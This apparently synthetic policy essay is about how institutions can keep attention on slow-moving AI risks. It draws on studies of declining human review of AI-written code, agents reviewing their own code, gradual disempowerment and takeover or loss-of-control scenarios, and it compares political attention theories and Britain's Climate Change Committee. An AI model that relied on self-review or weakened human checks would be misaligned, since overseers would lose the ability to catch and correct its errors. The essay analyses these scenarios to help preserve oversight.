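# How institutions can keep attention on slow-moving AI risks

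## Which AI risks build up slowly, and how much attention do they get?

Some of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do will come as an event, such as a cyberattack, a system failure or an accident with victims. Other harm may build up gradually as people check AI output less carefully, companies loosen their safety commitments a clause at a time, and the systems become more capable. A slow-moving risk, in this sense, is one that grows without any single event to mark its arrival. Governments find such risks hard to work on because ministers and legislators can attend seriously to only a few issues at once, and the latest event tends to take priority. Climate change, pensions and infrastructure pose much the same difficulty, and over several decades governments have built institutions meant to keep attention on them.

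Software development offers a well-measured case. Programmers normally have a colleague read each change before it goes into a shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares one company before and after a "2x mandate", a push to produce software faster with AI. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the remaining human review became thinner. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

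Nothing visibly broke, and the company accepted and later undid changes at about the same rates as before. That is somewhat reassuring, but the acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality once the standard for acceptance has changed. The mandate and the switch to automatic approval were ordinary management decisions, and newspapers and regulators would have had little reason to ask about either.

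### What makes a crisis creep

This pattern fits what crisis researchers call a creeping crisis. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines one as a threat to something that a society values or needs in order to survive. The threat evolves over time and space, precursor events give early signs of it, attention to it varies, and the authorities do too little about it.

A threat that evolves over time and space has no clear starting point or single location. It can speed up, stall or reverse, and it can appear in several places at once. Antibiotic resistance, for example, develops from poor prescribing in many countries and appears in hospitals far away. Something similar seems to hold for code review, where companies can each reduce human involvement without coordinating. At Meta, the amount of code in each human-submitted change rose by about 106% in a year, while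 the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes how the company responded by letting routine, low-risk changes proceed with minimal human involvement.

Precursor events are small incidents that make sense only as parts of a larger process. In climate change, they include forest fires and unusually warm summers. They are harder to spot in AI oversight. A bug that a hurried reviewer lets through looks like any other bug, and nobody is likely to record it as a sign that reviewing has got worse.

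Attention varies between audiences as well as over time. Experts in the Netherlands had warned about organised crime for years, but politicians had not made it a priority before a gunman killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum in September 2019. The next day, politicians called for an integrated approach. In the United States, the Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.

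Authorities can act and still respond insufficiently. Often they treat a symptom well, concern fades, and the underlying threat starts to grow again with fewer people watching. This is perhaps the most useful part of the concept for anyone designing an institution, since it implies that a partial success can cause an issue to lose attention it still needs.

One weakness of the concept is that whether a response is insufficient depends on the size of the threat, so someone who thinks the threat is small will find the response adequate. The examples are also clearest in hindsight, and Boin and colleagues say it is still an open question how to identify a creeping crisis before it becomes manifest. Calling an AI risk a creeping crisis therefore means guessing where it is heading.

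A risk is slow-moving when no event forces a decision about it, so the word "slow" can also mislead. On their account, a creeping crisis may go unrecognised for months or years, and they count COVID-19 as one, although it went from an outbreak in one country to a worldwide emergency within a few months. In AI, the whole build-up may take less than a year.

### Erosion of oversight

Erosion of oversight is the gradual loss of people's ability or willingness to check, correct or stop AI systems. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured something close to willingness. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents (programs that write and submit code largely on their own) had sent to public software projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their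 reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%, and comments on the code fell by 22%. Overall, 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

The main doubt is that the code may have improved, in which case reviewers may have been right to relax. All four of the main agents received updates during the year, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality. They interpret the fall in comments as a sign of habituation, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Their stronger evidence is that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, whereas better code should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. This is not conclusive, because experience and date are hard to separate over seven months. The shift is also clear only for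 GitHub Copilot. For the other three agents, the margin of error includes no change.

Other measurements point in different directions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent-written changes with no review at all fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for code by people. On its face this is the opposite of erosion. But a recorded review need not be a human one. When *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared changes by agents and by people within the same projects, it turned out that agents, or agents and people together, did most of the reviewing of agent-written code, and that a good part of the human contribution consisted of steering the agent. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said that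 their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote. (A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.)

In open-source AI research projects, people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that this gap disappears when each contributor, rather than each change, is weighted equally. A few very heavy submitters may account for much of it. Measuring the quality of oversight is a separate problem. People in software are handing over a growing share of checking to AI, and what is lost as a result remains unknown. AI review may turn out to be better than what it replaces, in which case the remaining worry would be that fewer people are in a position to notice when it fails.

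### Capability accumulation

Capability accumulation is the build-up of AI abilities through many modest advances, none of which prompts a decision by itself. One illustration is the computing power used to train AI models, which doubles every three to four months according to a 2023 review cited in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a survey of long-term national risks published in July 2025. At that rate, computing power grows eight- to sixteenfold in a year, but no single doubling differs enough from the one before to call for a new law.

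Growing capability is the most visible of the slow-moving AI risks, since companies publicize their new models and each launch is something of a news event. Capability is also not a harm in itself, and the same document lists better diagnosis and new drugs among the benefits of AI. The worry is justified only if abilities that looked harmless individually become dangerous in combination, and if nobody decided in advance what level of capability would require action.

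### Gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk

Beyond this point the evidence thins out, and what remains is mostly argument. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, hold that humanity could lose control of its own future without any sudden jump in AI abilities and without any AI system seizing power. Their case runs in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
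2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over the labour and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when companies use their wealth to shape the law.
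6. If the systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to secure even basic necessities.

The argument depends mostly on the unintended influence in step 2. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative. States funded by oil revenue have less reason to do so, and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The argument is that a government funded mainly by AI profits would resemble the oil states.

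Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might not notice and stop this. One is that a firm or country that keeps people in charge loses ground to competitors that do not. Another is that remedies move the problem elsewhere. If the state redistributes the wealth that AI creates, citizens come to depend on the state as it stops depending on them. The usual statistics might also look excellent for a long time, with strong growth, less crime and better public services, while people have less and less say in decisions. A government that watches only those statistics would see no reason to put the matter on its agenda, the short list of issues it is seriously working on.

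Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in this account pushes in one direction. He thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and come into conflict. The objection has force but does not settle the matter, because the argument from disempowerment is partly about why opposition would stop working. A strike, for example, achieves little when nobody needs the strikers' labour. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance builds while people still have leverage. If Jedlička is right, people will pay attention to the risk, though this may take the form of open conflict rather than early, orderly review.

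*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects. On the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions (manipulation, insecurity, loss of trust, economic upheaval) gradually weaken society until a triggering event, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse.

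The accumulative route ends in an event, which gradual disempowerment doesn't require, but the event comes too late to serve as a warning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places both ideas under "gradual loss of control" and stresses that many AI systems contribute, with no single one leading to a defining event. A regulator would therefore have no obvious system to recall. Much of the work of reducing the risk would have to happen after deployment, in how society adapts to AI.

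The main difficulty with the accumulative hypothesis is that it depends on critical thresholds, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting them to other work. Until they are set, it is hard to say how close a society is to one, or what evidence would count against the hypothesis. Jedlička's complaint about missing resistance also applies here.

### How much attention these risks get

News coverage is an imperfect measure of salience (how prominent an issue is in the minds of the public or politicians), but researchers can count it. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered online news about AI from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify articles that described effects of AI, summarise the negative effects, and sort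 these into seven categories of risk. Of the 12,385 articles with at least one negative impact, 9.3% fell into the category that covers over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency, the smallest share of any category. Misuse by malicious actors appeared in 31% to 39% of the articles from each country, and socioeconomic and environmental harm in 25% to 45%.

Rising inequality and environmental damage are slow risks that belong to one of the two most heavily covered categories, so the figures don't quite show that the press ignores slow risks. Something close to erosion of oversight did receive little coverage, perhaps because reporters seldom have a victim or a date to report when nobody makes a check. There is no agreed figure for how much coverage would be enough.

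The study has limits that affect the 9.3% figure. It covered only English-language outlets and excluded text behind paywalls, and nearly two thirds of the articles came from American sites. The language model was least accurate on this category, scoring 0.76 out of a perfect 1, compared with an average of 0.90 across categories. The data are also dated, ending before most of the evidence on code review begins and long before concern about AI surged in the US Congress in autumn 2026.

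Governments can keep lists of risks that do not depend on the news. The British government lists 26 chronic risks, including AI, separately from the acute risks in its National Risk Register, which are events serious enough to need an emergency response. The separate list is useful because a harm that never becomes an emergency does not fit easily in a register of emergencies. However, "chronic" is broader than "creeping". Boin and colleagues distinguish creeping crises, which are new and uncertain, from familiar long-running problems such as poverty, while the British list includes both new threats and old ones like fraud.

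The four pages on AI cover biased outputs, poisoned training data, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, job losses, inequality and energy use. They mention that automation could reduce income tax receipts, which is one of the links in the disempowerment argument, but discuss this only as a revenue issue. They don't mention people checking AI systems less or losing the ability to correct them. The nearest remark is that AI might make some jobs more accessible by deskilling them.

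The UK Government describes the analysis as "a snapshot in time" and plans a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which can sit until 2029. At the doubling rate given in the AI chapter, the computing power used to train AI could double twelve times or more between the two editions. The analysis is also not binding, and the mitigations it lists are examples that "may not represent current government policy".

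### Attention and action

An issue can get attention, such as a place on an official list, without anything else changing. Boin and colleagues write that "Attention is one thing, but what really counts is a response", and note that declaring a climate emergency left politicians as hesitant as before. Officials also sometimes deal competently with a problem that hardly any voter has heard of. Keeping an issue on the agenda and changing what people do about it are therefore separate results, and each needs its own evidence.

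Governments have tried five designs that are relevant to one or both of these results. A standing commission is a permanent body with its own members, staff and remit, unlike an inquiry that reports once and closes. A mandated periodic review is an assessment that the law requires at fixed intervals, whatever is in the news. A sunset clause makes a law, power or body expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. A long-horizon indicator is a measure that an agency publishes in the same form for many years, so that slow trends become visible. An automatic trigger sets off a specified action when an indicator crosses a set value. Because it needs no new decision, it is the only one of the five that could in principle work while nobody is paying attention.

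## How does political attention rise and fall?

The best-known account of how public interest in a problem comes and goes is more than fifty years old. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, wrote at the height of the American environmental movement and expected enthusiasm for it to fade in time, though more slowly than enthusiasm for most causes. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

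1. Before discovery. The problem exists and may already be at its worst. Some specialists and campaigners are alarmed, but hardly anyone else is.
2. Alarmed discovery. Often after a dramatic event, the public takes fright. People are also confident that the country can solve the problem quickly if it tries.
3. Counting the cost. It becomes clear that a solution would take a lot of money and would hurt groups, sometimes very large ones, that benefit from things as they are.
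4. Decline. Some people lose heart, some find the subject threatening and avoid it, and some get bored. Meanwhile another problem is usually entering its second stage.
5. Aftermath. The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that the government set up earlier mostly carry on.

A standing institution does most of its work in the fifth stage, after the public has moved on. Downs thought that such bodies often still have some effect then, and that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public never discovered. The US federal government usually creates and reorganises the most agencies in a field when public concern peaks or just after. Legislators therefore tend to design these bodies while people are frightened and optimistic, even though the bodies will mostly operate after those feelings have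 faded.

Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle, most likely those that most people do not suffer from, whose causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and which are not exciting enough to hold the public's attention. Less thorough review of AI-written code fits this description fairly well. Programmers and their employers save time, any harm comes later and to other people, and few people would find the subject exciting. A risk like this may never reach the second stage, because no dramatic event introduces it to the public.

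The cycle is a rather loose theory. Downs argued from examples and did not say how long each stage should last, so almost any rise and fall in interest fits it. It is more useful for describing what an institution has to survive than for forecasting.

### Limited room on the agenda

Downs explained the decline mainly by the public's moods. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked instead at how much a government can handle at once. A government can work on thousands of issues in parallel by handing them to committees and agencies. But large changes usually need its leaders' attention, and leaders can take up only a few issues at a time.

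Most of the time, a small group of officials, legislators and interested companies handles each issue. They share a view of it and make small adjustments. Signs of trouble accumulate without much response, partly because leaders are busy elsewhere and partly because the rules of government make any change hard. If the signs eventually attract wider attention, newcomers join in and describe the issue differently, and policy changes a great deal in a short time. The obstacles that keep policy stable for long periods therefore also make change sudden when it comes.

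The main evidence is the pattern of changes in American federal spending since the late 1940s. Jones and Baumgartner found many tiny changes, more very large ones than a bell curve would predict, and relatively few moderate ones. If governments adjusted each programme in proportion to need, we would expect many moderate changes from year to year. Limited attention would produce the pattern they found, but so would a system with many opportunities to block a decision, and the spending figures alone can't show how much each contributes.

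Their history of American nuclear power is more encouraging for anyone worried about slow risks. In the 1950s a small group controlled nuclear policy, and most press coverage was favourable. Critics then took their safety concerns to courts, state regulators and other congressional committees, and the industry was already in decline before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Safety had reached the political agenda without a disaster, although the critics were organised and had existing power stations to campaign against.

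Voters' priorities can change much faster than policy. Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026) reports that in mid-February 23% of American registered voters named the economy as the most important issue and 20% named immigration. After a military campaign against Iran had begun, a combined 29% named foreign policy or Iran in a poll by the same organisation, according to The Daily Signal's *What's connecting with voters right now?*. By early May, the economy was in first place again, at 28% (Napolitan News Service, 2026). The war had not ended, and part of the shift may have been a reaction to its effects. In Gallup's monthly polls (2026), the share of Americans who named fuel prices as the country's most important problem rose from under 0.5% in February to 4% in May.

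### Policy windows

John Kingdon, another political scientist, wanted to know why a proposal that has been around for years suddenly becomes law. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He concluded that three processes run largely independently: officials come to see some conditions as problems, specialists work out and refine proposals, and politics shifts with elections, changes of personnel and the national mood.

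A policy window is a short period in which supporters of a proposal that is ready can connect it to a problem and to politicians who want to act. A new administration may open one, or a focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm that draws attention to a problem. The window closes if nobody makes the connection. It may also close because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, or because the people who cared about it have left their posts.

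Kingdon's account differs from Downs's in treating public concern as only one ingredient. A wave of concern can pass without effect if no workable proposal exists. In AI, somebody would need to have decided beforehand, for example, what adequate human review looks like and how to require it.

Kingdon also noticed that some policy windows open on schedule. When a programme's legal authority is about to expire, Congress has to consider renewing the programme, even if nothing has happened to draw attention to it. Mandated reviews and sunset clauses are attempts to create such windows. A scheduled window provides an occasion to act, but the proposal and the political will have to come from elsewhere.

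### Patrols and alarms

A legislature can learn about problems at agencies by looking for them or by waiting for complaints. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls these police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, through hearings, reports and inspections. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, object to them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

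Other scholars had criticised Congress for neglecting oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that it had sensibly chosen alarms over patrols. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that troubles nobody, and legislators earn little credit for correcting it. With alarms, the people affected do most of the work of detecting problems, and legislators step in where constituents are already unhappy and will be grateful for help. When a law's goals are vague, complaints also help legislators work out what those goals should have been.

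The argument is persuasive when people know they have been harmed. For an alarm to sound, someone must suffer a harm, notice it, trace it to a decision, and think it worth complaining about. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe groups pulling these alarms when they are dissatisfied with an agency's decisions. With a slow-moving risk, this process can fail at every step. When a reviewer starts to approve AI-written code after a quick glance, the reviewer saves time, the programmer gets an answer sooner, and the company ships its product earlier, so everyone close enough to notice is content. A user who later loses data will complain about the bug rather than the hurried review that missed it.

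Researchers and campaign groups can raise the alarm on other people's behalf, and many do so about AI, but legislators may not believe them. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) reworked the theory by asking when legislators can learn from what others tell them. That depends on whether they have reason to believe the informant, for instance because the two want similar things or because raising a false alarm would harm the informant. An expert forecasting harm has little evidence beyond the forecast, unlike a constituent who can point to an injury. Even when an alarm is believable, Hall and Miler (2008) point out, individual legislators still have to decide to intervene, and political scientists knew much less about those decisions than about the formal procedures.

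Patrols are the obvious remedy, and Congress does more of them than its reputation suggests. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) counted many kinds of oversight action and concluded that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. But frequent oversight doesn't guarantee that anyone is looking at the right thing. The original argument was about agencies that depart from what Congress wants, whereas much of the erosion of AI oversight happens inside private companies, which legislators often have no routine right to inspect. Patrols also remain politically weak, because one that finds nothing for several years is easy to cut.

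### Does crowding out change decisions?

To show that distraction changes what a government does, researchers need a distraction unrelated to the problem. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg used other news events, such as the Olympic Games. They studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, and compared whether the United States sent relief when American television news was busy with whether it did so for similar disasters at quieter times. They measured how busy the news was by the time evening broadcasts gave to the day's top three stories.

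Disasters that happened when there was a lot of other news got less coverage and were less likely to receive relief. By the study's estimate, a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving American help. The Olympics don't make an earthquake in another country less serious, so the natural explanation is that coverage influenced the decision. Coverage also depended heavily on the type of disaster. A food shortage had to kill roughly 40,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of appearing on the news. This is perhaps the study's most relevant figure for slow-moving risks because food shortages develop slowly, although they also differ from eruptions in other ways, such as how striking they look on film.

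This is strong evidence, but it concerns a small, routine decision by officials who already had a relief budget and a procedure for using it. Passing a law on AI is a much bigger undertaking. A crowded news agenda would probably delay it at least as much, but the study doesn't test this.

Elections can also give politicians more reason to spend on disaster relief than on preparedness. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra combined county results from American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but gave it no detectable reward for preparedness spending, even though they estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

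The $15 is an average for past spending and would presumably fall if governments spent much more. Voters need not be foolish to produce this result, because people can see who sent a relief payment, but few know what their county spent on flood defences. Either way, politicians have more incentive to fund relief than prevention. This matters for AI because the benefit of careful oversight would mostly consist of harms that do not happen. Keeping a risk in the public eye may therefore not be enough to get money spent on prevention.

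Attention may also have become shorter. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) examined how long topics stay popular in several kinds of media. On Twitter, a hashtag that reached the worldwide top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics reached about the same peak but rose and fell more steeply. The researchers found similar acceleration in films, books and online searches, but not in scientific publishing or on Wikipedia. They could reproduce the acceleration with a model in which people have a fixed amount of attention and the supply of content keeps growing.

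A bill has sponsors, hearings and a timetable, which make it harder to drop than a hashtag, so we can't infer that government agendas have also sped up by a third. In science and on Wikipedia, the exceptions to the speed-up, people keep working on a subject after it has stopped being news.

### Is worry a fixed pool?

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that a new fear pushes out an old one. If this is right, campaigners for different causes are competitors, and warning about distant AI risks reduces worry about present ones. The idea is easy to confuse with the claim that political agendas have limited room, which could be true even if people could worry about any number of things.

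Gallup's annual survey of how much Americans worry about each of 16 national issues offers a rough check on the theory. According to Word & Brown's *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026), the average share who worry "a great deal" fell from 46% in 2025 to 43% in 2026, so the total is not constant. The average share was only 38% in 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic began, which could mean that the pandemic drew worry away from more familiar issues, as the theory predicts. But yearly averages can't show whether this happened, because conditions in the country changed too.

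Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*, using surveys, news coverage and Twitter posts from the pandemic. People who became more worried about Covid-19 did not become less worried about climate change, and if anything the two worries rose together. But as the pandemic took over the news and social media, people wrote less about the climate, which suggests that attention was limited even though worry did not seem to be.

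Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Critics had argued that talk of human extinction diverts people from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, showing them news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

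The experiments were large and the researchers had registered their plans in advance, so the result deserves a good deal of confidence, but it covers only reactions to a few headlines, measured soon afterwards. A newspaper story about extinction could still take the space of one about bias, and a parliamentary hearing on one could displace a hearing on the other. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) ranked existential risk fifth of six categories by prevalence in the news of 27 countries, so it has not taken much space so far. People who work on different AI risks probably need not fear each other's warnings, but they do have reason to compete for committee time.

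### Concern about AI and priority for AI

American polls from 2026 show the same gap between worrying about something and putting it first. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 91% of adults considered guardrails on AI important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by seven percentage points in a year, to 27%.

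In questions about priority, people weigh AI against other issues, and their answers depend heavily on how many issues they may choose. In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues on a list were among the most important to their vote, and they could pick more than one. Registered voters in the same poll, described in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026), also said what should be a high priority for the next Congress. A July poll for the news company Puck (2026) allowed voters only a first and a second choice. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff guessed which three issues would matter most to voters.

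| What people answered | AI | Cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| Among the most important issues for their vote (EconoTimes) | 35% | 84% |
| High priority for the next Congress (Sanders and Catalini) | about 40% (new AI laws) | about 80% |
| First or second most important issue (Puck) | 4% | 45% |
| In voters' top three, according to congressional staff (Punchbowl News) | 6% | 93% |

About a third of voters count AI among the issues that matter to them, and very few put it at the top. The last row may matter most for the agenda, since these staff help decide what legislators spend time on. They made their guess in the spring, and some may have revised it since. The order at the top had not changed just before the November elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as the leading priorities in Gallup's October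 poll.

EconoTimes reports that 30% of Gallup's respondents called the construction of data centres extremely important to their vote, against 47% for the situation in Iran. These respondents may care more about electricity bills than about what the computers inside are doing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". People who live near a data centre can raise an alarm about it, but the gradual loss of human checks on AI has no physical location and so no neighbours to object.

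Politicians can still act on an issue that is a low priority. In July, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. This gives politicians some freedom to act without breaking with their own party, but it also means neither party has an obvious reputation to defend if it drops the subject.

### What an institution can change

No institution can make the public care about a slow risk for twenty years. It can do four more modest things, though they don't all affect the same outcome.

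A mandated review or a sunset clause can guarantee an issue a hearing on the legislative calendar, even if no one has complained about it. Legislators may still take no action after the hearing.

Under a duty to respond, the government must reply publicly to a body's advice by a deadline, though it need not accept the advice. This lets the body press for an answer about a risk that has no victims to complain about it. It also makes a failure to reply publicly visible, which may matter to a minister even when few voters are following the issue. The government can still get around the duty, most obviously by sending a polite reply with no substance.

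An institution can use sunset clauses and automatic triggers to change what happens by default. Limited attention normally favours existing policy, because any change needs busy people to agree on it. With these rules, inaction no longer preserves the existing policy. This approach comes closest to changing policy without first winning attention. But it depends heavily on the people who write the rule, who have to choose a default or an indicator before they know how the risk will develop. Legislators who come to dislike the result can still repeal the rule.

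Finally, it can keep staff and money from being diverted to the next crisis. Specialists who measure a slow trend are easy to reassign when something urgent comes up, and Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters will not punish the government for moving them. Fixed terms, separate budgets and legal limits on reassignment make such transfers harder. These protections keep people working on the problem and proposals ready until there is a chance to adopt them, but ministers can still ignore a well-funded office unless something obliges them to listen.

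## Do standing commissions keep an issue on the agenda?

Britain's Climate Change Committee is the longest-running test of legally requiring ministers to listen to advice. It was the first independent expert body of its kind, and by 2021 more than 40 countries had some form of climate advisory body, according to *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* (Dudley, Jordan and Lorenzoni, 2021). The committee cannot make policy, but a legal timetable brings its advice before ministers and Parliament whether or not the climate is in the news.

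### How the Climate Change Act works

The Climate Change Act, passed in 2008, binds the government to a target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The target was originally an 80% cut from 1990 levels, and since 2019 it has been at least 100%, known as net zero. Carbon budgets set interim legal limits on the country's emissions, each covering five years, and the government has to set them 12 years ahead, as Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) explains. The committee recommends a level, ministers consider the advice and propose their own, and both Houses of Parliament vote on it.

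In February 2025, the Climate Change Committee recommended that emissions in the seventh carbon budget, which covers 2038 to 2042, should be 87% below 1990 levels. Ministers proposed the same figure, and the Commons debated it on 24 June 2026 (Westminster Brief transcript). Parliament then passed it into law, "in line with the Committee's advice", according to the committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law*.

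*Analysis*, by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a British research group, notes that the sixth budget never had a full debate in the Commons and was dealt with by a small committee of MPs. By 2026, when the whole House debated a budget, the Conservatives had promised to repeal the Act. The timetable led to a decision both times, but the debate probably happened because the parties disagreed.

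Setting a target also doesn't guarantee funding to meet it. CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reports that, around the time of the vote, the prime minister announced a cut in the energy department's capital spending to fund defence.

Between budgets, the committee reports every year. Section 36 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* requires it to tell Parliament what progress the country has made, what more it needs to do, and whether it is likely to meet its budgets and the 2050 target. In its report of June 2026, the Climate Change Committee (2026) concluded that the government "is not moving fast enough". Emissions had fallen to half their 1990 level, the country had met its first three budgets, and it was well on track for the fourth. But those budgets date from before the net zero target. For 2030, Britain has promised other countries a cut of 68%, and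 the committee sorted the reductions still needed by how far it believed in the plans for them:

| State of the government's plans | Share of the cuts needed by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Credible | 44% |
| Some risks | 15% |
| Significant risks | 19% |
| Insufficient | 4% |
| No plan | 17% |

A table like this gives an opposition MP or a journalist something specific to ask about, and because the committee makes a similar assessment each year, they can also ask what has changed. (The share with credible plans had gone up since 2025.)

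Under section 37 of the Act, the minister must then lay before Parliament a response to the points in each report from the Committee on Climate Change by 15 October. The minister can extend this deadline by an order that takes effect unless Parliament objects. NQA's *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report* (2024) records that the minister moved the deadline to 31 October in 2023 and to 19 December in 2024, an election year.

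Members of Parliament decide what to do with the government's response. *National climate advisory bodies* (Averchenkova, 2026) compares nine climate bodies and points out that the British Act has no procedure for Parliament to assess the response or demand more. Select committees may choose to take it up in their ordinary work.

The courts have mattered more than this might suggest. The Act obliges the government to prepare policies for meeting its carbon budgets, and campaign groups can ask a judge whether it has done so. In July 2022 the High Court ruled the plan for the sixth budget unlawful because ministers had not published enough detail about how they would meet it. They produced a second plan in March 2023, and the court ruled that unlawful too in May 2024. Both judgments took the committee's views into account (Chan, Averchenkova and Keuschnigg, 2024, *Why the UK's Climate Change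 Committee is crucial*). In the terms McCubbins and Schwartz used for Congress, the committee's routine monitoring is "police patrol" oversight, and its findings help outside groups raise "fire alarms".

A third plan followed in October 2025, four years after the first. According to the Climate Change Committee, it projects slower emissions cuts from transport and buildings than the plan it replaced, partly because some technologies had spread slowly and partly because ministers had lowered their ambitions. The lawsuits twice forced the government to explain itself but could not make it more ambitious.

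### What politicians do with the advice

In *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) collected every mention of the committee in parliamentary debates from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used the committee's work, most speakers supported it, and its influence grew over the decade. MPs treated it mainly as a trusted source of information, citing it on carbon budgets but also on energy policy and spending on flood defences.

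According to a summary from the Grantham Research Institute, the London School of Economics centre where the study was done, MPs mentioned the committee 484 times and members of the House of Lords 372 times, including in debates on 21 new government bills. MPs mentioned it about once a week, almost five times as often as they mentioned the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Opposition politicians cited the committee more often than expected from their numbers, usually to press the government to do more. Sam Fankhauser, who wrote the summary and co-wrote the study, sat on the committee until 2016. That is some reason to be careful with his view that the committee "clearly made a material difference", though not to doubt the counts.

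A follow-up by Averchenkova and Machani (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, draws on more than 1,700 parliamentary contributions from 2019 to 2025, about twice the earlier total in a shorter period. The two studies may have counted slightly differently, but it seems unlikely that Parliament was losing interest.

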